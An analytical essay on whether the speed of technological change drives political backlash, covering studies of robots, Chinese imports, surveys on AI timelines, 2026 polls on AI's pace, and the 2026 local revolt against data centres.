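Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, used German employment records to study which workers automation harmed. An earlier version of the paper estimated that each robot replaced about two manufacturing jobs, or about 275,000 in total between 1994 and 2014. That is about 14,000 a year in a country much smaller than the United States. New service jobs made up for the whole loss.

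German firms that adopted robots mostly kept their existing workers, moved them to new tasks, and hired fewer young people. Gallego and Kurer report that the existing workers accepted lower wages in return for this security, and that young people chose other occupations. A similar pattern appeared in American areas exposed to Chinese imports, where the fall in young recruits explains more than half of the decline. Unions in the United States seem to have made a similar trade. Gallego and Kurer cite research by Zachary Parolin, who found that in highly unionised regions and industries, people in routine occupations kept their pay but the number of such jobs fell more.

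A study by Benjamin Lerch found that six in ten American workers displaced by robots left the labour force. Younger ones often went back to education, while older ones retired early or claimed disability benefits. Dauth's team did not study voting, so we cannot tell whether Germany's gentler adjustment led to a smaller backlash.

New technology also creates many winners. Computers make educated workers more productive, and in Germany the main gains from robots went to managers and engineers. Gallego and Kurer call these people "ordinary winners". They are less visible than the losers but more numerous, and they tend to support established parties. This is one reason Gallego and Kurer doubt that technology will cause a large backlash. Trade creates winners too, but most of them gain a little from lower prices and may never connect the savings with China.

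People hurt by technology may also have trouble identifying the cause. Gallego and Kurer give three reasons: technological change is complicated and hard to observe, people find it easier to blame an outside group than a machine, and politicians gain more by attacking foreigners than by attacking software. In France, companies that bought robots grew and hired more workers while their competitors shrank, so a worker who lost his job at a competitor might never see the robot responsible.

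But many people do blame technology when asked. In a 2014 survey of Americans who were out of work but able to work, 35% said technology replacing jobs was one reason, slightly more than the share who blamed jobs going overseas. In 2017, 58% of Americans wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could replace with machines, even if the machines were better and cheaper. These figures, which Frey and colleagues cite, suggest that politicians neglected the subject of robots more than voters did. Trump hardly mentioned technology in 2016, but he promised to bring back factory and mining jobs, many of which machines had taken.

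### Did the faster shock win more votes per job lost?

A rough calculation from these estimates suggests that each job lost to Chinese imports moved fewer votes than each job lost to robots. If speed added to backlash, we would expect the opposite.

The average commuting zone's exposure to Chinese imports rose by about one point between 2000 and 2012. This increase lowered the share of working-age people with a factory job by 1.54 points and the share with any job by about 1.3 points (1.54 × 0.86). Each point of exposure raised the Republican presidential candidate's vote share by 1.7 points by 2016, so each point of lost employment was associated with a Republican gain of about 1.3 points (1.7 ÷ 1.3).

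Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of local people in work by about 0.4 points compared with other areas. The same increase gained Trump 1.3 points of the vote, or about 3.3 points for each point of lost employment (1.3 ÷ 0.4). The vote shift per lost job was about two and a half times as large for robots, the slower change, as for Chinese imports.

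| Change | Estimated loss | Jobs lost per year | Link to votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese imports, US | 1–2 million factory jobs, 2000–07 | 140,000–285,000 | 1.7 points to Republicans, 2000–16, per point of exposure |
| NAFTA, US | 5–8% of jobs in the most exposed counties by 2000 | About 1% of local jobs | Exposed counties left the Democrats |
| Robots, US | About 400,000 jobs since the early 1990s | About 15,000 | 1.3 points to Trump, 2012–16, per robot per thousand workers |
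| Robots, Germany | About 275,000 factory jobs, 1994–2014, offset by services | About 14,000 | Not studied by Dauth and colleagues |

The difference is too uncertain to count as evidence that slow change provokes more anger. Using the simple comparison within states for robots, 0.5 points per robot, lowers the robot figure to about 1.4, close to the figure for imports. If critics are right that imports eliminated only half as many jobs as Autor estimates, the import figure doubles to 2.6. The margins of error on the two vote estimates are wide enough on their own that the two effects could be equal. Still, the calculation makes it hard to argue that the China shock provoked much more anger per job lost because it was fast.

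The two cases also differ in other ways. The robot estimate covers one change of candidate, from Romney to Trump, while the import estimate covers sixteen years and several kinds of Republican candidate. Many of the factory jobs lost to Chinese imports were in low-paid parts of the South, many of which already voted Republican, while robots mostly went to car plants in swing states. Voters could also find a party willing to act against imports, but nobody offered to remove the robots. Both groups of workers who lost out ended up voting for Trump, who blamed foreigners for all the losses.

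One estimate for western Europe suggests that the same rise in exposure to Chinese imports added about 6 percentage points to the vote share of protectionist right-wing parties where the national economy was not growing, but only about 1 point where it was growing by 4% a year. If that is right, differences in economic growth could easily hide any difference between the political effects of fast and slow shocks.

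Reviews agree that economic losses help populists, but not on how much. Gábor Scheiring and colleagues (2024), in *The Populist Backlash Against Globalization*, combined 36 studies that tried to establish cause and effect. Every study found that economic insecurity increased support for populists, and a common estimate was that it explained about a third of their recent gains. The review also found signs that journals favoured positive results, but the link remained after correcting for this. Yotam Margalit (2019), in *Economic Insecurity and the Causes of Populism, Reconsidered*, is more sceptical. He argues that an economic shock can change enough votes to decide a close election and still explain only a small part of populists' overall support.

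Neither review compares fast losses with slow ones. The studies they cover rarely could, because nearly all research on imports, robots and voting measures exposure over a fixed period, such as 2000 to 2008 or 2011 to 2015. Imports from China grew slowly in the 1990s and quickly in the 2000s, so researchers could compare how votes responded to a point of exposure in each decade. But exposure in the two decades has a correlation of 0.57 in Autor's data. Places heavily exposed in the 2000s had often been exposed in the 1990s too, so the effects of the two would be hard to tell apart.

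## What people say when told AI will come sooner

Researchers who study votes struggle to separate the effects of a loss's speed and size, but in a survey experiment they can choose the pace. Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University probably came closest to changing speed alone. They gave Americans different dates for when AI that could take their jobs would arrive.

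### The experiment on dates

In March 2024 Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults, randomly divided into four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace people in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The text said this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth group, the control, received no date.

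Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, and how sure they were. They also rated their worry about losing work and their views on several policies, including limits on automation, money for retraining and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The design draws on construal level theory, the psychological theory that events feel more concrete the nearer they seem. If that applies to jobs, the people who read about 2026 should have been the most worried and the most supportive of government action.

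Shorter timelines generally raised neither worry about job loss nor support for any of the three policies the study asked about. This is according to the abstract of Menon and Zhang's article, reprinted in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a date for AI's arrival, their members were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but they wanted the same policies.

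In its press release, UC Merced says people given shorter timelines were slightly more anxious. That is hard to reconcile with the abstract and with a later statement in the release that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that readers may have found 2060 more believable than a claim of imminent disruption. One significant result out of three could also be due to chance.

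### Did anyone believe the dates?

A survey of this size can miss modest effects. If the four groups were equal, each had 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that splits people about evenly, the margin of error for the difference between two groups is about 5.6 percentage points. Menon and Zhang could therefore have missed a rise of three or four points in support for limits on automation among people who read 2026 instead of 2060, though they would probably have detected a rise of ten.

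A more serious problem is that the dates hardly changed what people expected. UC Merced reports that people who read a forecast predicted automation somewhat sooner, but that shorter timelines did not meaningfully alter their views on when the job losses would come. As a hypothetical example, suppose support for limits on automation rises by 0.3 points for every year sooner that people expect AI to arrive. Support would rise by about 10 points among readers who fully accepted 2026 in place of 2060. If the text moved the average expectation by only three years, support would rise by about one point, which is too little to detect in this sample. The experiment is good evidence that reading a forecast does not change what people want from the government, but much weaker evidence about people who are already convinced that change will be fast.

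People commonly doubted a date as near as 2026. Many respondents to a Swedish survey in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) thought that human-level AI was more than 20 years away. Americans' expectations may also be long-held and stable. GovAI's *Trend across time*, which compares recent survey answers with polling from the 1980s onwards, concludes that Americans do not think labour market disruption will increase with time.

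The texts also gave the year AI would arrive, not how quickly jobs would then disappear. AI could arrive in 2026 and take thirty years to spread through offices and hospitals, or arrive in 2060 and replace their workers in five. The date also affected how much each reader stood to lose, since a 45-year-old in 2024 will be 81 in 2060 and long retired. Readers of the 2026 version had less time to prepare and more at stake, so it is surprising that they did not react more strongly, unless they did not believe what they read.

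### Forecasts and experience

Most of the people who resisted change in the historical cases had already lost something or had watched their neighbours lose it. Britain's miners struck in 1984 partly against closures they only expected, but many had already seen other pits shut. An American reading a paragraph about experts has no comparable experience to go on.

Earlier experiments with written information, including Zhang's *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022), gave similar results. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) write in *Rage Against the Machine?* that in Zhang's experiments, information about the risk of automation, whether general or about the reader's own job, changed people's factual beliefs but not their policy preferences. They add that experiments of this kind often fail to change behaviour even where real contact with a technology does.

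To test the effect of using AI, Haslberger and colleagues recruited 1,041 British adults of working age with ChatGPT accounts in July 2023 and gave them three office tasks, such as improving an email about a workplace dispute. They encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Those encouraged to use it were no more afraid of losing their jobs than the others. They had a more favourable view of AI and were less likely to want the government to limit it, but they were more supportive of generous social policy. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people who saw the tool work expected to gain from it themselves and worried about others who would not.

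Using a chatbot for half an hour is not like losing a job, and people who already had accounts were probably not the most fearful. The political scientist Andy Hall argues in Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* that the real political backlash to AI has not begun. If he is right, we can learn little about what form it will take from surveys of people who still have jobs.

Menon and Zhang also asked their questions before most of the political argument over AI had started. In Hopkins's research on immigration, sudden local change hardened attitudes mainly when politicians and the press were already treating immigration as a threat. By the autumn of 2026, AI had become an issue in American elections and some heads of AI companies were asking for a slowdown. The same paragraph might have more effect now.

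### Stories about AI, and who signs a petition

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), by Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, reports a much larger experiment that measured a step towards action as well as opinion. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They preregistered the study, filing their plan before collecting the data. Some respondents read one of three versions of a statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician. The optimistic version promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and the balanced version combined the two and called the future uncertain. A control group read nothing.

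Even in the control group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. Respondents could also choose one of three Change.org petitions matching the three statements, and 45% of the control group said they would sign one.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
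| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

The balanced statement made people more likely to want government action and less likely to sign anything. The pessimistic statement produced the largest rise in demand for intervention but no statistically detectable increase in signatures. About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the same people again and found no remaining effect on policy views.

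About 43% of all respondents said they intended to sign a petition, but about 3% went to the website and signed. The survey's design explains some of the gap, because the polling company would not let the researchers put the link next to the question, and respondents had to wait until the end of the survey for it. Still, a gap that wide is a reason not to treat survey answers as a forecast of unrest.

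Battiston and colleagues think their results help explain why parties had said so little about AI. Hearing both sides moved people towards the middle, so a politician would have gained little by taking an extreme position. That was a reasonable reading in 2024, but the American midterm campaigns of 2026 have made it look less secure. Even in the study, the statements pushed opinions further apart among people without work, people over 65, people who disliked technology and people in jobs highly exposed to AI. Two of these groups, those without work and those in highly exposed jobs, would matter most if AI began to eliminate jobs on a large scale.

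None of the statements said how fast the change would come, so the experiment tests the tone of a message rather than the pace of change. It is a useful comparison with Menon and Zhang's experiment because its groups were more than four times as large and could reveal effects of three points. The statements moved demand for intervention by 2.6 to 6.7 points, and the effect on policy views had disappeared about two months later. Giving a date in a survey text probably also has a modest and brief effect, if any.

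### Slowing the change or compensating the losers

People who feel threatened by new technology might want the government to slow it down, or they might want money and training. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) reports on a survey in Spain that asked about both. It covered 3,100 people in the workforce, aged 18 to 64, in November and December 2018. Of these, 53% thought new technology would be good for their own job prospects and 19% thought it would be bad.

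Respondents said whether the government should speed up or slow down workplace adoption of new technology, and whether it should spend more on unemployment benefits and public services. Before answering these questions, a random third of them answered one about how technology would affect their work, which was meant to bring the subject to mind. Another third answered a similar question about trade.

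In the control group, which had no such reminder, 66% wanted adoption to go faster, 29% wanted the government to do neither, and fewer than 5% (at most about 25 people) wanted it slower. People who wanted to slow adoption were more worried about technology, averaging 0.63 on the researchers' measure of concern, compared with 0.36 among people who did not. Thinking about technology also made worried people more likely to favor slowing it. Gallego and colleagues found little sign that either worried workers or those in the most automatable jobs wanted more compensation.

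The wording may explain part of this. Both questions about compensation mentioned higher taxes, but the question about slowing technology mentioned no downside. The strongest answer available was "slow down a lot", so workers who wanted to keep the machines out altogether had to choose the same answer as workers who only wanted more time. Support for slowing a technology therefore doesn't prove that people object to its speed.

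Other research is divided on compensation. Haslberger and colleagues note that most studies comparing people in more and less threatened jobs find more support for benefits or redistribution among the threatened. Experiments have found a much weaker link. Battiston and colleagues describe a recent one by Massimo Anelli and others, in which workers watched videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected their support for a tax on automation and for regulation of AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. This matches the Spanish pattern, which concerned new technology in general.

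Gallego and colleagues suggest several reasons why workers might prefer delay to money. Most people would rather keep their occupation than live on benefits, and workers in routine jobs tend to have middling incomes, so they may expect to pay for redistribution rather than receive it. Concern was highest among people aged 55 to 59 and slightly lower among those closer to retirement. That fits the idea of an adjustment rate, since a person about to retire can leave before the technology arrives, while someone a few years younger may have neither time to retrain nor a pension to live on.

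How much people value work for its own sake may matter too. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India and asked what guaranteed income would persuade them to leave their job. Most would leave for their current salary, but a fifth would refuse even 120% of it, a share that was much the same for people on low and high incomes. No compensation that a government could plausibly offer would make up for the loss of work for that fifth, though it might for the majority. The offers were hypothetical, and real ones would be harder to turn down.

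### What polls show about pace

Most Americans say AI is developing too fast when pollsters ask them directly about its pace. In an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, 64% said it was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% thought the pace was about right, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

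Other pollsters had asked similar questions earlier in the year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports on a February survey, and YouGov (2026) on two polls for The Economist in May and early June.

| Poll, 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
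| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | – | 2% | – |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC in Labow, 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

These polls show no rise during 2026. Among people with an opinion, the share who said "too fast" was 75% in February and 65% in September, which might be a fall. But almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion, and people who would have told Pew they weren't sure may have chosen "about right" instead. The safest conclusion is that roughly two-thirds of Americans held this view all year, while the technology kept advancing. If people were responding closely to the current speed of AI's progress, we might expect their answers to have changed more.

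Earlier polls are harder to compare. In an Axios Harris poll from May 2025, 77% of Americans agreed that companies should "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time" (AURN News, *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly*, 2025). The wording encourages agreement, since disagreeing could seem to mean not wanting companies to get it right. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for limits on AI, nearly three-quarters supported slow and heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove it safe. The questions in both polls combine speed with safety, so the results can't show which of the two people cared about.

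### Is "too fast" a complaint about speed?

Someone who dislikes AI will probably call any pace too fast, and many people dislike it. In *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the full report on its February survey, Pew Research Center found that more adults expected AI to have a bad effect on them and on society than a good one.

But dislike of AI can't account for everyone who said it was moving too fast. In the YouGov poll of early May, 71% said so and 51% were pessimistic about AI's effects on society, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Even if every pessimist said "too fast", another 20% of Americans must have said so without being pessimists. In the poll at the end of May, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly, and 65% agreed with a remark by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI will open up new ways of doing things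 that people cannot yet imagine. At least 30% of the public must therefore hold both views. Among Republicans, 66% thought AI was advancing too quickly, but only 28% expected it to affect their own lives badly.

Some people call AI's pace too fast even though it hasn't developed faster than they expected. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that a slight majority of Americans thought AI had developed faster than they expected. In a YouGov poll from early May, reported by the technology news site TechRadar, 51% thought so, 20 points below the share who called the pace too fast.

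According to TechRadar, people in the May poll also doubted whether governments, regulators and society can keep up. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. These answers resemble Polanyi's comparison of the rate of change with the rate of adjustment, but they are not direct evidence for it, because the pollsters did not ask people to explain their answers about pace.

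Politics also affects the answers. In a YouGov poll at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In an AP-NORC poll in September, the shares were 76% and 54%. Both parties live with the same AI, so its speed can't explain why the gap widened. By then President Trump had argued against slowing AI, saying it would give China an advantage, and some of his supporters may have adopted his view. The change of pollster and differences in how many people gave no opinion may also explain part of the gap.

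The questions are also about how quickly companies develop AI, not how quickly firms adopt it or jobs disappear. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, and described a stream of self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway all day. That fear is about the size of the loss. He might be just as unhappy if the trucks arrived in 2040, though he would be 72 by then and might have retired.

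People do not seem to ask for every new technology to be slowed down. In 2018 fewer than one in twenty of the Spanish survey's control group wanted slower adoption, while in 2026 nearly two in three Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The surveys differ in country, year and question, and calling something too fast is easier than asking a government to slow it, but the gap is too large for a general dislike of new technology to explain.

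Researchers could easily run a cleaner test. They could tell one group that AI will eliminate a fifth of all jobs by 2030 and another that it will eliminate the same fifth by 2045, check that both groups believe it, and offer a choice between delay and compensation at the same cost. Menon and Zhang gave groups different arrival dates, but until someone also holds the total loss fixed, we can know from polls that most Americans object to the pace of AI, but not whether they would object less to the same AI if it came more slowly.

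## The opposition to AI in 2026, before mass job losses

While two-thirds of Americans were telling pollsters that AI was developing too fast, some were also trying to block its infrastructure, mainly data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI systems. Local governments passed hundreds of restrictions on data centres in 2026, and in November voters in dozens of towns rejected data centres by large margins. In most of the historical cases, people resisted after they or their neighbours had lost work. The opposition to AI came before it had cost many people their jobs, so neither the size nor the speed of past job losses can explain it.

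### Few jobs lost so far

American employers blamed AI for 121,401 of the job cuts they announced between January and October 2026, about a fifth of the total, according to *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026). The figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. The United States has about 160 million jobs, so these cuts amount to fewer than one job in a thousand over ten months. By comparison, Britain's underground miners lost 24% of their jobs a year after 1984.

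The count of job cuts blamed on AI may be too high, because companies may blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway and may not carry out every cut they announce. But it also leaves out firms that stop hiring because software now does the work. Announced cuts blamed on AI had slowed before the November elections, to 1,265 in October, compared with an average of about 12,000 a month over the year to that point.

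Economists at Goldman Sachs see no wave of layoffs from AI yet, Cameron reports. They expect hiring, layoffs and unemployment to stay low through 2027, and AI to displace more workers after that. They also warn that the full effect may not appear until a recession, because routine jobs have tended to disappear in recessions and not come back.

The losses so far may have fallen mostly on young people. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford University found in American payroll records that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. Hiring in technology slumped over the same period for other reasons, so AI may not have caused all of the decline. If it did, the losses resemble those in New York's composing rooms,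 where young people never got the jobs and few of them protested.

### How fast AI was spreading

AI was advancing much faster than it was eliminating jobs. *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites two studies that found the capabilities of the leading models doubling about every four months since 2024. McGuire calculates that the best models will be 250 times as capable by the presidential election of November 2028, which takes eight doublings, or 32 months. One of the studies tracks how long a task a model can complete, so the number doesn't mean that AI will do 250 times as much work or replace 250 times as many people.

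People took up chatbots quickly too. Wooldridge (2026), in *AI Is the greatest grievance machine ever*, notes that it took four decades from Edison's first public demonstration of electricity for many ordinary Americans to have it at home, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within months. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because electricity companies had to wire every house, whereas ChatGPT's users already had phones and the internet. Businesses have been slower to adopt AI. In the US Census Bureau's survey, about 4% of firms used AI to produce goods or services in the autumn of 2023 and about 10% two years later.

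Data centre projects also reached many places for the first time. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) lists 2,191 projects and places nearly all of them in 703 counties. In at least 191 of those counties, the first recorded project appeared between January 2025 and August 2026. Many projects are still plans. Of the 898 whose announcement month is known, builders had started on 388 by October 2026 and developers had cancelled 95.

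If speed provoked the opposition, it was probably the speed of AI's development or of the building boom, because firms were adopting AI more slowly and few workers had yet lost jobs to it.

### Restrictions, cancellations and votes

Between January 2017 and October 2026, local governments in 445 counties adopted 603 moratoria (temporary bans) and other restrictions on data centres. Miklian dates 534 of them to 2026. Birmingham, Alabama, for example, paused applications for large new data centres for 180 days in March 2026.

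Opponents also stopped or delayed many individual projects. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year, roughly as much as in the whole of 2025. The count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Relae, a different tracker that counts only cancellations, found that community pushback ended 16 projects in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier (McLaren, *Data center cancellations double*, 2026).

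States moved more cautiously. In early 2026, legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoria. Maine's legislature passed one that would have paused construction until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, later began the first statewide pause on new "hyperscale" (very large) data centres.

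In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on building data centres in March 2026. Sanders argued for it partly on grounds of pace, saying that a pause would "give democracy a chance to catch up", according to *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about data centres. In September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason magazine, the bill would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities, along with systems with certain listed "precursor" traits, but would only pause other advanced development. It has not become law.

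Opponents have mostly worked through public hearings, council votes and elections, though there has been some violence. In Festus, Missouri, voters removed every council member who had supported a $6 billion data centre. Years earlier, a plan for a 2,000-acre development in Prince William County, Virginia, led to recalls, resignations and primary defeats of local officials, according to an activist quoted in Fortune (2025).

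On 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections for Congress, voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures, according to a count by the bank J.P. Morgan that Cameron cites. Others counted 42 of 42 or 46 of 47, depending on which measures they included. The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required a review and a public hearing before the town approved any large industrial project. Harwood's ballot did not mention data centres.

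The widest count comes from Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, a pollster who tracked the results on election night.

| What the measure did | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Asked voters' opinion of data centres (advisory) | 10 | 81% |
| Decided on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Banned data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Paused development (all in Maine) | 7 | 74% |
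| Banned those above a certain size | 14 | 71% |
| Set general rules for approving projects | 5 | 51% |
| Set conditions for a tax break | 1 | 87% |

Voters seem to have wanted to keep data centres out rather than have them arrive more slowly. If they had objected mainly to the pace of building, we would expect pauses to have done better than bans, but pauses did slightly worse than outright bans and slightly better than bans on large data centres. The comparison is loose, because all the pauses were in one state and voters who would have preferred a pause often had only a ban to vote for.

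President Trump also proposed compensation, in the form of a "data center dividend." Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports that the proposal seems to have backfired, and that Heatmap's own poll helps explain why.

The places that voted on data centres are not typical of the country, since many measures reach the ballot only because opponents have gathered signatures. But polls found broad opposition elsewhere too. In NBC's exit poll, which Lundry cites, 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their own community. CBS also found 76% opposed, with 62% of Republicans against. Miklian could match 38 of the places that voted to their 2024 presidential result, and 29 had backed Trump.

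### Did it change who won?

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterms, and several candidates who campaigned against data centres won prominent races. Sherrod Brown took a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". Gina Hinojosa became governor-elect of Texas after promising to halt new projects, which could affect up to 88.4 gigawatts of planned capacity, according to Heatmap News' *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026). Heatmap News nonetheless concludes that data centres probably did not change many votes.

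Estimates of how much the issue mattered depend heavily on how the question is asked. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In a survey by TrueDot.ai, only 3% named data centres as their most important issue. Lundry describes an experiment in the same survey, in which a random half of the sample was asked how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". The other half was first asked whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said yes. OpenAI paid for the survey, but the effect of the wording is hard to dismiss because respondents were assigned to the two questions at random.

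Comparisons between places are more informative but still weak. Talking Points Memo's *Data Centers* reports that The Economist found in October that people living within two kilometres of a data-centre site were about six percentage points more likely to support the Democrats than people living further away, and that there had been no such gap six months earlier. Because the gap is new, it can't be explained simply by data centres being in Democratic areas. But these areas may have been shifting for other reasons, such as rising house prices or electricity bills.

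An analysis by the group Humans First found that Republican counties with data-centre projects had swung away from the party, according to Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026). Most of the country was moving the same way, so the swing is evidence of opposition to data centres only if these counties moved further than similar ones. A report linked from McLaren's page found mixed effects in rural counties.

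Even if data centres moved votes, the gains went to the Democrats, who are not an extreme or anti-system party. The clearest result of the opposition in 2026 was a reversal of local policy, and the evidence of radicalization is much weaker.

### Does opposition follow construction?

Miklian offers the best local data on what sets off a restriction. He followed 2,781 counties month by month from January 2017 to October 2026, until each adopted its first restriction or the period ended. On average, about one county in a thousand adopted its first restriction each month. Comparing counties in the same calendar month, he found that the monthly chance of a first restriction was 1.76 percentage points higher in the six months beginning with the announcement of a county's first project. It was only 0.38 points higher in the next six months and 0.49 points higher after that.

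Restrictions therefore peak when people learn of a project, usually before anyone has built anything. That fits a reaction to sudden news, but the drop after six months is partly a product of the method. The counties most likely to act leave the comparison once they have acted, so those that remain are less inclined to. A council also gains little by acting late, because a developer with permits can usually go ahead under the old rules.

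More than half the counties that restricted data centres, 256 of 445, had no project on record. Miklian thinks that many councils were preparing for future proposals, and some may have copied their neighbours. His estimate of how much one county's restriction raises the chance of another nearby is too uncertain to show whether they did. But 27% of counties with a project restricted data centres, compared with 10% of those without one.

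His main comparisons use the date of a county's first project, so they can't show whether opposition follows the pace of construction, its total amount or local electricity prices. A researcher could test this better by using the same records to compare counties where developers planned the same total capacity, some in a single year and others over five years, and adjusting for changes in electricity prices. Until someone does this, the evidence on pace comes mostly from trends in opinion.

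Those trends don't fit a simple reaction to AI's speed, because opposition to data centres seems to have grown without a matching rise in concern about AI's pace. The share of Wisconsin voters who thought the costs of data centres outweighed their benefits rose from 55% in October 2025 to 69% in March 2026 and 76% in August, according to Straight Arrow's *Data centers could define the midterms. Just look at Texas*. Over much of the same period, the share of Americans who said AI was moving too fast stayed at about two-thirds. Wisconsin is only one state, though, and the questions differ.

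Restrictions also stopped less construction than one might expect from their number. Builders had started on 16% of the projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement, compared with 47% of other projects. But most of the projects in those counties were announced in 2026 and had little time to start. After adjusting for announcement date and project size, Miklian found a gap of 7.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Some councils, including Birmingham's, exempted projects already under review, and two went ahead in Birmingham.

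### Why people objected

People's stated reasons for opposing data centres had little to do with losing their jobs. In the TrueDot survey that Lundry cites, higher electricity bills came first at 23%, followed by harms from AI and strain on the grid, both at 15%, and water use at 13%. OpenAI had an interest in a finding that opposition was mostly about things other than AI, but other research had similar results. In *The Infrastructure Divide*, 44% of the Reddit posts were about water and power use, the largest theme, while 13% were about political opposition. In a University of Massachusetts survey that asked 1,000 Americans to explain their views in their own words, 28% mentioned environmental damage and 15% their quality of life, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

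The size of the projects makes these worries understandable. According to a post in *The Infrastructure Divide*, a single 800-megawatt data centre planned for Independence, Missouri, would use nearly five times as much power as all the city's existing customers combined. Lundry cites a University of Houston poll in which three-quarters of Texas voters expected a local data centre to raise their bills. He calls the midterms an affordability election, in which data centres were the one cause of high prices that people could see and vote against. His argument explains the local landslides well, but the polls can't show whether data centres had actually raised bills in the places that voted against them.

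Opposition was also stronger to data centres closer to home. A Stockton University poll found that New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. Hostility to AI can't explain this 25-point rise, since the AI would be the same wherever the building stood. The rise looks more like the usual local resistance to noise and heavy water use. Some of the 40% who opposed data centres nationally may object to AI itself.

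Many opponents resented how officials and companies made the decisions. In the TrueDot survey, 28% said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, and 23% cited the data centres themselves. Developers often negotiate tax breaks and land deals with officials in private before residents hear of a project. In Texas, the sales-tax exemption for data centres may cost the state $3.3 billion. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, that people connected the exemption with the closure of their schools. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes disputes over land as a proxy for anxiety about what AI will do to jobs and daily life.

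Wooldridge cites a poll in which 40% of Americans feared losing their job to technology, up from 28% two years earlier. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg 2026) notes that Sanders released a report in October 2025 warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. If no new jobs replaced them, total employment would shrink by about 9% a year, slightly faster than employment in West German coal mining did between 1957 and 1968. Because the forecast losses are both large and fast, fear of them would not show whether people minded the size or the speed.

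AI companies have added their own warnings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that whole categories of jobs will disappear, and Alex Karp of the software company Palantir has predicted deep social upheaval. Wooldridge thinks the public resents these men partly because they predict harm and then go ahead anyway. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how much the warnings contributed to the resentment. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, a politician's pessimistic statement about AI affected policy views only briefly. Repeated warnings from the people building the technology might have more effect.

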